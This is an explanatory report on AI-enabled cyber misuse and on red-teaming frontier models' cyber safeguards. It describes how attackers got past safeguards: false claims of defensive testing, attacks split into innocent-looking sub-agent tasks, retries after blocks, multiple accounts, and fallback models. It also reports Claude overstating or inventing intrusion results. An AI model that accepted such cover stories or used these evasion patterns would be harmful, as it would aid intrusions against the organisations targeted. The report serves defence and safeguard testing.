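# Red-teaming, misuse reporting and cross-account detection at frontier AI developers

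## How customers misuse AI agents and what has been reported

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models and sells access to them. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI and Google. Their models now work as chatbots and as agents, which carry out a task in steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Programmers use agents to write and run code, but some customers have used the same abilities to break into computer networks. Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, scanning traffic for signs of an attack, and restricting who gets access.

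Developers keep records by account, the customer identity to which they tie usage, payment and sanctions. Each account contains sessions, which are continuous runs of a model, each with its own context (the text available to the model). A campaign is all the sessions and accounts that attackers use for one goal. In a distributed attack, they divide the campaign so that each session or account looks harmless, and a developer who reads sessions one at a time may find nothing objectionable in any of them.

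### What the developer can see

Customers reach a model by several routes, and the route largely decides what the developer can observe.

| Route | How it works | In the developer's view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | A person types into a website or phone app | The conversation, uploaded files, login, payment and network data | What the person does with the answers |
| Coding agent | A program on the customer's machine carries out the model's commands and returns the output | Prompts, commands and returned output, plus the account data | Whatever the customer does outside the agent |
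| API key | The customer's own software sends requests, with a secret key to identify itself | Requests and replies, tied to the key and its account | The software around the model and the people using it |
| Cloud platform | A cloud company sells the model next to its other services | Varies with the contract; the cloud company holds the billing record and often the traffic | Often the customer's identity |
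| Open-weight model run elsewhere | Anyone downloads the trained model and runs it on their own or rented machines | Nothing | Everything |

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and found that 80% of them had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A coding agent runs in a loop. The customer states a task, and the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command. The program on the customer's machine runs the command against whatever systems that machine can reach, then sends the output back to the model, which picks the next command. Because the model runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, every prompt, tool call and returned output passes through them. When the customer is an attacker, the developer therefore has something close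 to a transcript of the break-in from the attacker's side.

The transcript is missing a lot, though. The developer sees the victim's systems only through the output that the agent returned, and has no access to the victim's own logs. It also cannot easily tell whether the target agreed to the attack, because companies pay specialists to find weak points by attacking their systems, and these authorized penetration tests produce much the same text as criminal attacks.

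Account data, including payment details, phone numbers, network addresses and the timing of requests, fills some of the gaps, but attackers work around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a threat report, a developer's published account of misuse campaigns it found and stopped. It describes propaganda operators who reached Claude through VPNs, foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and third-party services that masked their addresses. Other attackers used stolen keys or bought access from resellers, so their traffic appeared under somebody else's name.

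Open-weight models leave the biggest gap, because once a developer has published a model's trained parameters, it can't see the traffic of people who run the model themselves and has no account to ban. An attacker can also send some steps to a frontier model and the rest to a local one, so that the frontier developer sees only part of the activity. For a while, the damage was limited because open models were less capable than closed ones, but that may not last. The UK AI Security Institute has said that open models could soon reach cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

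### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that made distributed misuse a public issue. The operation ran on Claude Code, and Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's internal designator for people who abuse AI). Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

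The attackers mostly used existing open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. They connected these to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to tools. Their own engineering went into a framework that directed Claude. After a human operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server, checking whether a password worked or extracting data from a database, and gave each one to a separate Claude sub-agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing.

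The framework kept track of the attack as a whole, recording how far each intrusion had got, determining when to move to the next phase and collecting results from many sessions. A sub-agent checking a password therefore could not see the purpose and had little basis for refusing, because refusal training works on what the model can see. According to Anthropic, Claude did keep one record that linked the sessions. It wrote running notes in structured files, listing the services it had discovered and the credentials it had harvested, so that work could resume days later or pass to another operator.

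People stepped in at a few decision points to approve the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this figure on the pace of operations, request volumes and activity patterns but didn't define a unit of work, so the figure is best read as a rough judgement. Two examples in the report allow a crude check based on time. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, a database theft, Claude took two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was therefore between 1% and 14%, which is in line with or a little below the 10 to 20% implied by Anthropic's estimate.

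When used to break into systems, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results. Developers who read such transcripts also have to check the results, since an agent's claim that it has broken in is weak evidence that it did.

According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. During the ten-day investigation that followed, staff mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate and worked with the authorities. They used Claude itself to analyse the large volume of data. The successive bans suggest that the first alert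 exposed only part of the campaign and that investigators used it to trace the rest.

Anthropic has not explained how it joined the evidence from separate sessions, or how it decided that several accounts belonged to the same group. It may have used shared infrastructure, the agent's own notes and overlapping target lists, but this is a guess. Security researchers criticised the company for not publishing technical traces that would help others recognise the attackers. Anthropic did say that it had improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, and that it was building early-detection systems and new techniques for investigating "large-scale distributed cyber operations". The need for new investigation techniques suggests that the existing ones had worked poorly.

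### A year of banned accounts

The best public source on how attackers ordinarily use AI is a study by Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic. They examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had flagged some of the accounts, and the company's investigators had found others. The 832 are a subset of all such bans, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to describe what the user had been doing.

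For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the attack techniques from it and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that security teams use to classify what attackers do. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which range from scouting a target to damaging it. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics.

They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They chose to add these components because traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Somebody who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim would score zero under such a formula, even though a developer would badly want to notice them. The drawback of adding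 is that a high score indicates a worrying case but doesn't predict that an attack would succeed.

The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic's own summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), also reports that attackers moved from using AI to get into a system towards using it once they were inside. Between the two halves, account discovery (listing the user accounts in a network after a break-in) rose 8.9%, while phishing, a common way to break in, fell 8.6%.

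The second finding is weaker than the summary suggests. In the longer paper, Guru and colleagues call the change a "subtle directional shift" and note that AI use stayed concentrated in the early stages of an attack throughout the year. Most accounts were still preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to write malware, while 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to the next inside a network. But those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and lateral movement distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other technique.

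Several signals that investigators traditionally rely on were poor guides to risk. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), as did the number of techniques an account used (r = 0.27). Risk profiles did not differ significantly between people who used only the chat app, only the API or only coding agents. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Its distinguishing feature was the framework that chained the techniques together, and the MITRE catalogue has no entry for such a framework. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques account by account would therefore have ranked the most dangerous campaign in the sample alongside dozens of medium-risk ones.

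The rise in the higher-risk share from 33% to 56% may reflect changes in what Anthropic could detect as well as in what attackers did, because the sample includes only accounts of people it caught. In a hypothetical example, 600 low-risk and 600 higher-risk attackers hold accounts in each half of the year. In the first half, the developer catches 40% of the low-risk group (240 accounts) and 20% of the higher-risk group (120 accounts), so the higher-risk share is 33%. In the second half, its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches) on the higher-risk group rises to 51%, and nothing else changes. It now catches 306 higher-risk accounts and the same 240 low-risk ones, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% without any change in attackers' behaviour.

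Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. But to explain the entire rise, detection of higher-risk accounts would have had to improve about two and a half times as much as detection of low-risk ones. That is a large difference for six months, but it is possible because Anthropic was rebuilding its classifiers during that time, following GTG-1002. Some of the increase is probably real, but the study provides no way to estimate how much.

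The way the accounts were selected also limits the findings. The paper uses cases with plenty of detail, and an agent that runs commands all day leaves more detail than a short chat, so the 80% figure for Claude Code may partly reflect what was easy to document. The paper also treats each account as one actor, so a group that ran its campaign through five accounts could appear as five middling actors instead of one serious one. The sample doesn't show how many attackers there are in total, and it doesn't cover those who were careful enough to escape notice or who used another company's model. The paper states that the number of actors is growing, but a change in the make-up of a selected sample cannot establish that.

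### The picture by November 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, so the report shows what attackers can do but can't be used to estimate how often they do it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have tighter safeguards. Attackers in all the cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they did not need the best model available.

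By then, the approach that had looked exceptional in GTG-1002 had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. This is partly because anyone can now download a framework such as PentAGI, which supplies much of the scaffolding that the GTG-1002 operators had to build themselves.

GTG-20006 is an example of misuse by a capable state-linked group. Anthropic describes its activity as Russian espionage, consistent with public reporting that links the actor to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group was particularly interested in drone technology. It exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone vision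 system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The group's most consequential innovation was using AI agents in a loop to keep its malware undetected. The agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until the products no longer flagged it, then prepared it for use again. Defenders have long relied on newly published detections to force attackers to spend time and money on new tools. Here the agents did the retooling, and the human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' written instructions. Anthropic says that "at least in theory" such attackers can now get round detections faster than defenders can write them.

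Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy. A human made each targeting decision, but some scheduled jobs ran with nobody involved. The company also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations where a person directed every step.

The case also shows that one company may see only part of an operation. The group reached some of its targets by compromising companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirecting guests' traffic to its own servers. Anthropic had evidence of the attackers building and running their tools. Microsoft's threat researchers, working from a different vantage point, had already published an account of the Wi-Fi technique in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

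Google both develops a frontier model, Gemini, and owns Mandiant, a firm that victims call in after a break-in. For the May 2026 edition of its threat tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on Mandiant's cases, on Gemini and on its own research. The November edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), describes a system that the group's analysts named "exploit_agent". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after a patch to infer which flaw the patch repairs. It then drafts an attack on that flaw and launches it against systems that have not yet been updated, without anyone approving the individual steps. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The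 attribution to Russian-speaking hackers is based on Russian-language comments in the code.

Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from end to end, though one of them, Kelli Vanderlee, called it the first example "that we identified" (Information Age, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). Anthropic had already described frameworks that scouted targets, broke in and stole data for hours or days with minimal supervision. The system's design matters more than whether it was first. It combines models that the attackers host themselves with models from outside providers. Google learned about it from an attacker's server, whereas a provider whose model compared two versions of some web software would have seen a routine programming request.

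Otto also relays Google's count of 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The counts include zero-days of every origin, so the rise is consistent with AI helping attackers but doesn't prove it. However, after vendors patched two flaws in the PHP programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

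At the start of November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were still saying that experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The two statements cover slightly different things, but the tone had clearly changed. The NCSC attributed the rise to freely available attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Developers receive no traffic from attackers who run open models, and traffic sent through a reseller reaches them under someone else's name.

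The NCSC was fairly calm about the attacks themselves. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC expects that this could change if their makers start to care about stealth. The noise helps a victim with a competent security team more than it helps a developer, because it is on the victim's network, where the developer has no sensors.

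Developers therefore have three tasks: testing, detection and disclosure. The GTG-1002 operators got past Claude's training with a cover story and a list of small jobs. A developer should find such openings before attackers do by authorizing people to try to defeat its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Some attackers will still get through, so the developer also has to detect them, and it must join evidence across sessions and accounts to catch a campaign whose separate parts look innocent. Disclosure is necessary because the model developer, the victim, the security firm and the government agency each hold different evidence, and none of them can understand the whole attack unless the others publish or share what they have.

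## Red-teaming the safeguards against cyber misuse

Red-teamers attack a developer's product as a hostile customer would. They usually look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, an account of the models' tests at release, also counts custom software and teams of cooperating agents as jailbreaks, so the framework that GTG-1002 built around Claude would qualify. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one task, such as exploiting a particular flaw, while a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Universal jailbreaks are much more dangerous because an attacker only has to find one.

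A thorough red-teaming exercise starts with specifying which attackers to consider and measuring what the model could do for them without safeguards. Testers then attack the whole product, and the developer compares the results with pass marks it set beforehand. The testing starts again after each repair.

### Attackers and failures

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the nearest thing to a shared starting point. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report separates deliberate misuse from unintended hazards, and compares the thresholds at which each company requires further assessment of a model or stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds are variations on two outcomes, in which the model either lets people with little expertise carry out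 sophisticated attacks or carries out an attack from start to finish with no human involved.

Developers' thresholds for cyber risk differ a lot. Meta's first threshold is the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network. OpenAI has a High level and a Critical level, and a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic uses two tiers and put Mythos 5 in the lower one, but added stronger safeguards to the public version because the model did so well on its cyber tests.

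Thresholds determine when a developer needs safeguards, but they are a poor guide to what testers should try. Several depend on undefined words such as "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum also notes that the companies mostly worry about low-skilled attackers and generally leave out skilled, well-funded ones, although Microsoft's top level refers to them. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were both state-linked groups, so a test plan based only on the thresholds could miss the kind of attacker behind two of the most serious known campaigns.

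The usual practice is to write a list of forbidden tasks. Anthropic published a detailed one for Fable 5 that sorts cyber work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
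| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis, studying malware | Allow |

Dual use means serving defence and attack alike. The categories keep a tester from reporting every unblocked question about network scanning as a breach.

A stricter plan turns the list into scenarios. The Forum recommends specifying the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. One scenario might involve a criminal with ten accounts and a downloaded attack framework who wants to encrypt a company's files. Another might involve a state group with its own engineers and months to work on keeping its malware undetected. Writing these scenarios takes staff time and good intelligence about real attackers. Testing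 is the larger expense, because each scenario needs its own test and a fixed budget has to cover them all.

### Capability with the safeguards off

When a model fails at a harmful task, a safeguard may have stopped it or the task may have been too hard. A developer that can't tell which may credit its safeguards when the model only lacked an ability that the next model will have. The Forum therefore describes testing before adding safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible.

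Anthropic could separate the two questions because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Vetted partners get Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, and the public gets Fable 5, which has them on. Anthropic ran its capability evaluations on Mythos 5 and compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, previously its best generally available model. Mythos 5 reproduced known flaws in open-source software on 83.8% of tasks, compared with 78.1% for Opus 4.8. It turned crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A developer that had run only the reproduction test would have concluded that the new model hardly changed the risk.

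The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also tried early versions of Mythos 5 on cyber ranges (simulated networks). The model completed an attack on one corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it got as far as step 21 of 23. The ranges had no active defenders, so these results may overstate what the model could do against a company with a competent security team, but UK AISI thought the model would probably have done better if it had been allowed to process more text.

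Benchmarks also become less informative over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than the previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws. After this test and expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

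For the safeguard tests, Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would normally mean something had blocked the model. In a stricter version, testers run every task with the safeguards off and count only those the model can do. Suppose the model can complete 60 of 100 tasks without safeguards, and 6 when a jailbreak is used against the safeguards. The raw success rate is 6%, but the jailbreak has recovered 10% of what the model can do. The extra runs take computing time and require a copy of the model without refusal training, which the developer has to guard closely.

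In controlled trials, researchers give one group of people the model and another group ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how the two groups do on the same cyber tasks. Of the methods the Forum lists, this is the most direct test of whether a model helps novices, but it needs many participants and takes far longer than an automated benchmark.

### The product as sold

Developers sell their models with safeguards around them. The Forum divides these into model-level measures, such as training a model to refuse, and system-level measures, such as classifiers (smaller AI systems that read the traffic and can block a reply) and limits on who gets access. It adds a societal level, which includes sharing threat information with defenders. Testers can attack the first two levels, but attacking only one can give misleading results. OpenAI asks outside red teams to try to get past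 all its defences end to end, as a determined and well-resourced adversary would.

An attack can continue after a classifier flags it. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but Anthropic built an automated red-teaming agent that got it to complete 57% of a set of short offensive tasks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that in Anthropic's attack evaluations of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives attackers no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, and its evidence supports that. But Opus and smaller models were enough for the cyber attackers in its September 2026 threat report. A test of the whole product should therefore record what the attacker ultimately achieved, whichever model helped.

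Long sessions matter because they let attackers retry. In a hypothetical ten-step attack, the safeguards block each attempt at a step 90% of the time. An attacker who gets one try per step has a one in ten billion chance of completing the attack. If the attacker can rewind after each block and try each step up to 20 times, the chance of passing a given step rises to 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the chance of passing all ten to 27%. Anthropic's automated agent could run for 400 turns and rewind when blocked, so it covered this kind of attack.

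Bans reduce an attacker's chance of success, but they are less effective against someone with several accounts. Suppose that each try has a 0.1% chance of success and each failed try has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. With ten accounts, the chance is 61%. Testing a ban system on only one account would therefore overstate how well it stops attackers who can return under new names. Neither Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cyber tests nor *Path to Astra* reports a test in which the attackers spread their work over several accounts or returned after a ban. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, but it gives no results for either.

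Testing safeguards against attacks spread across accounts and sessions is expensive. The testers need separate identities, payment methods and network addresses, and the exercise has to run for weeks against the live review process. The developer's investigators shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, so they will spend some of their time investigating colleagues. But a test confined to one session provides little evidence about how well the safeguards work against distributed attacks.

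### Testers, hours and inside knowledge

Anthropic used a wider range of testers for Fable 5 than most developers publicly describe. Several of these testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, sometimes several malicious steps by an agent; no reliable complete attack |
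| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated agent | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
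| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

Skilled testers with good access found more. UK AISI found a partial bypass within hours, whereas participants in the public bounty together spent about 1,000 hours and broke two of the simpler tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because UK AISI counted answers to single questions and the bounty required a completed task. UK AISI also cautions that the time and effort it spent do not measure the relative strength of the safeguards, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long agent sessions in a short testing window. The difference still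 makes sense, because bounty participants could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. A real attacker can open an API account and keep retrying for as long as the account stays open.

The 5% figure for the automated agent also needs careful reading. The trade outlet SC Media gives the rates as 5.4% for Fable 5 and 56.6% for Opus 4.8, and quotes Anthropic as saying the tasks are "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex tasks in its production system. Because the tasks were mostly simple, some of the 5% may be harmless, but a low rate on short tasks also doesn't establish that the safeguards would hold through a long intrusion.

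Developers also have to decide how much to tell the testers. Outsiders commonly get the product and a set of example tasks. In a stricter test, they also learn which layer blocked them, how the classifiers work and perhaps what score each request received. A patient attacker can learn much of this over months, and a developer can't pay testers for months before every release, so telling testers at the start makes up for some of the missing time. It also means that more people hold information that would help a real attacker, so the developer needs to vet them and control what they keep. Anthropic does not state how much its outside testers knew about the classifiers. It also does not state how many people UK AISI assigned, so readers can't convert "two days" into hours of work.

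At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 1,000 hours of expert time cost $200,000, a modest expense by the standards of frontier development. Qualified testers are probably scarcer than the money to hire them, since they must understand both network intrusion and language models.

### Measures and pass marks

Four measures cover most of what a developer needs to know, and each can mislead if it appears alone.

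| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of attempts, tasks or whole campaigns in which testers reached a forbidden outcome | Changes greatly with the unit |
| Tester hours to first bypass | Working hours, added up over all testers, before the first success of a stated severity | Rests on a single event and depends on skill and access |
| Attack stage reached | The furthest point on a fixed list of stages, from scouting to damage, before the safeguards stopped the attack | Stages differ in difficulty and harm |
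| Time until detection and ban | Time from the first forbidden request to an alert, and from there to loss of access | Requires a test of the live review process |

An agent can break in within hours, as Claude did for GTG-1002, so a ban the next day may come too late. The closest published figure on detection speed for Fable 5 comes from a run of ExploitBench with its safeguards on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Nobody in that test tried to disguise the work, so the result measures recall on undisguised attacks. Anthropic does not report how far the exploits had progressed when the safeguards flagged them.

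It is better to write down the pass marks before testing than to follow the usual practice of judging afterwards whether the results are good enough. Almost any result can look acceptable in hindsight, especially to people who have spent months on a release. A developer might require that experts find no universal jailbreak in 400 hours of work, that no tester complete any of the named scenarios, and that the median time to a ban stay below one hour. Someone other than the head of the product should decide whether the release has passed. This approach may delay a launch.

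Anthropic came close to setting a pass mark when it wrote that it expected its classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI got answers to single questions within hours, and after about two more days it got an agent to take some malicious steps. It did not achieve a reliable complete attack, but it was still testing when Fable 5 came out. This could be a pass or a fail, depending on what counts as holding. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark to check that conclusion against.

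Part of the difficulty is that jailbreaks differ so much in seriousness. Anthropic has drafted a scale with its industry partners that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
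- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the score for going beyond existing tools is zero, the jailbreak counts as CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner finds the flaw. A pass mark based on this scale would need regular revision, since a bypass becomes less severe as other models catch up.

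### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent tries and none succeeds. If the true success rate per try is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n for n tries, or 3/300 = 1% here. The result is consistent with any true success rate from zero to about 1%.

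Even a success rate well below 1% would mean poor protection against a persistent attacker. At a true rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Yet safeguards with that rate would pass the 300-try test 74% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has no more than a 5% chance of success, the developer would need about 58,000 test tries without a single success. Only automated testing or a very large bounty can produce that many tries.

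The public bounty on Opus 4.8 recorded two successes in about 100,000 attempts, a rate of 0.002%. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. But 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many must have been small variations on an idea that had already failed. They therefore carried much less information than 100,000 independent attempts would. Suppose 300 failed attempts consist of ten ideas with 30 variations each, and the variations of an idea always succeed or fail together. The testers have then made only ten independent attempts, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26% instead of the 1% that 300 independent failures would give.

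Attackers also break the independence assumption by learning. Each block shows them what the safeguards detect, and they can adjust the next try accordingly, so their chance of success rises. Once a technique works, they can reuse it, and its success rate may jump from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit came from repeated iteration with a custom harness. For this kind of attacker, the number of hours before the first bypass is more informative than a success rate, because it measures the effort needed to find a technique that makes later attacks easier. The formula 3/n is still a useful check on overconfidence, because even under the most favourable assumptions, a developer that reports no successes in 50 tries has ruled out very little.

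The main figure on cyber misuse in *Path to Astra* is the refusal rate on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, which was 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past refusal fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI presents the refusal rates as evidence about the model's own refusals, and system-level classifiers, offline detection and bans add further protection. The share of requests that get through the whole product's safeguards should therefore be lower, but *Path to Astra* doesn't report it.

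OpenAI also leaves out the number of requests. The margin of error on 91.5% would be about four percentage points either way with 200 requests, and about one with 2,000. *Path to Astra* doesn't report the number of tester hours, how far any attack got, or whether the requests that Astra failed to refuse produced anything useful. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, says that the improvement extends to longer sessions and that new automated red-teaming confirmed it, but again gives no figures for cyber misuse. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is much more informative, although it too has no figure for the time until a ban.

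### Repair and retest

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government applied export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

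The severity of the jailbreak is debatable. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. On the draft severity scale, a finding like this would score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check it.

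The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't state how many prompts the figure covers, or how well the classifier works against an attacker who knows about the repair and adapts. After a repair, developers usually do regression testing, in which they replay every known jailbreak to check that none works. OpenAI did this for Astra. Regression testing takes little effort because software can do it, but it only checks for old problems. In a stricter test, the developer gives skilled testers the repaired product, explains what has changed, and pays them to find a way round it. OpenAI partly met this stricter standard for Astra by adding a new round of attacks by its latest automated red-teamers.

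Every change to the model or a monitor makes older results less relevant. The numbers in the Fable 5 system card cover the safeguards as of early June, and by July the product had a new classifier. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. UK AISI did not get to test it before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described another upgrade, again split into a public model with strong cyber safeguards and a version for organisations that pass a check. The June results can't replace tests of Fable 5.2, because its underlying model is more capable and attackers have had more time to study it.

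A full exercise after every change would be too slow when new versions arrive every two or three months. A reasonable compromise is to run regression tests and the automated agent after each change, and to bring back expert testers when the underlying model, the classifiers or the fallback model changes substantially. The developer should decide what counts as substantial before the change, for the same reason it sets pass marks before a test.

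### The cost to defenders

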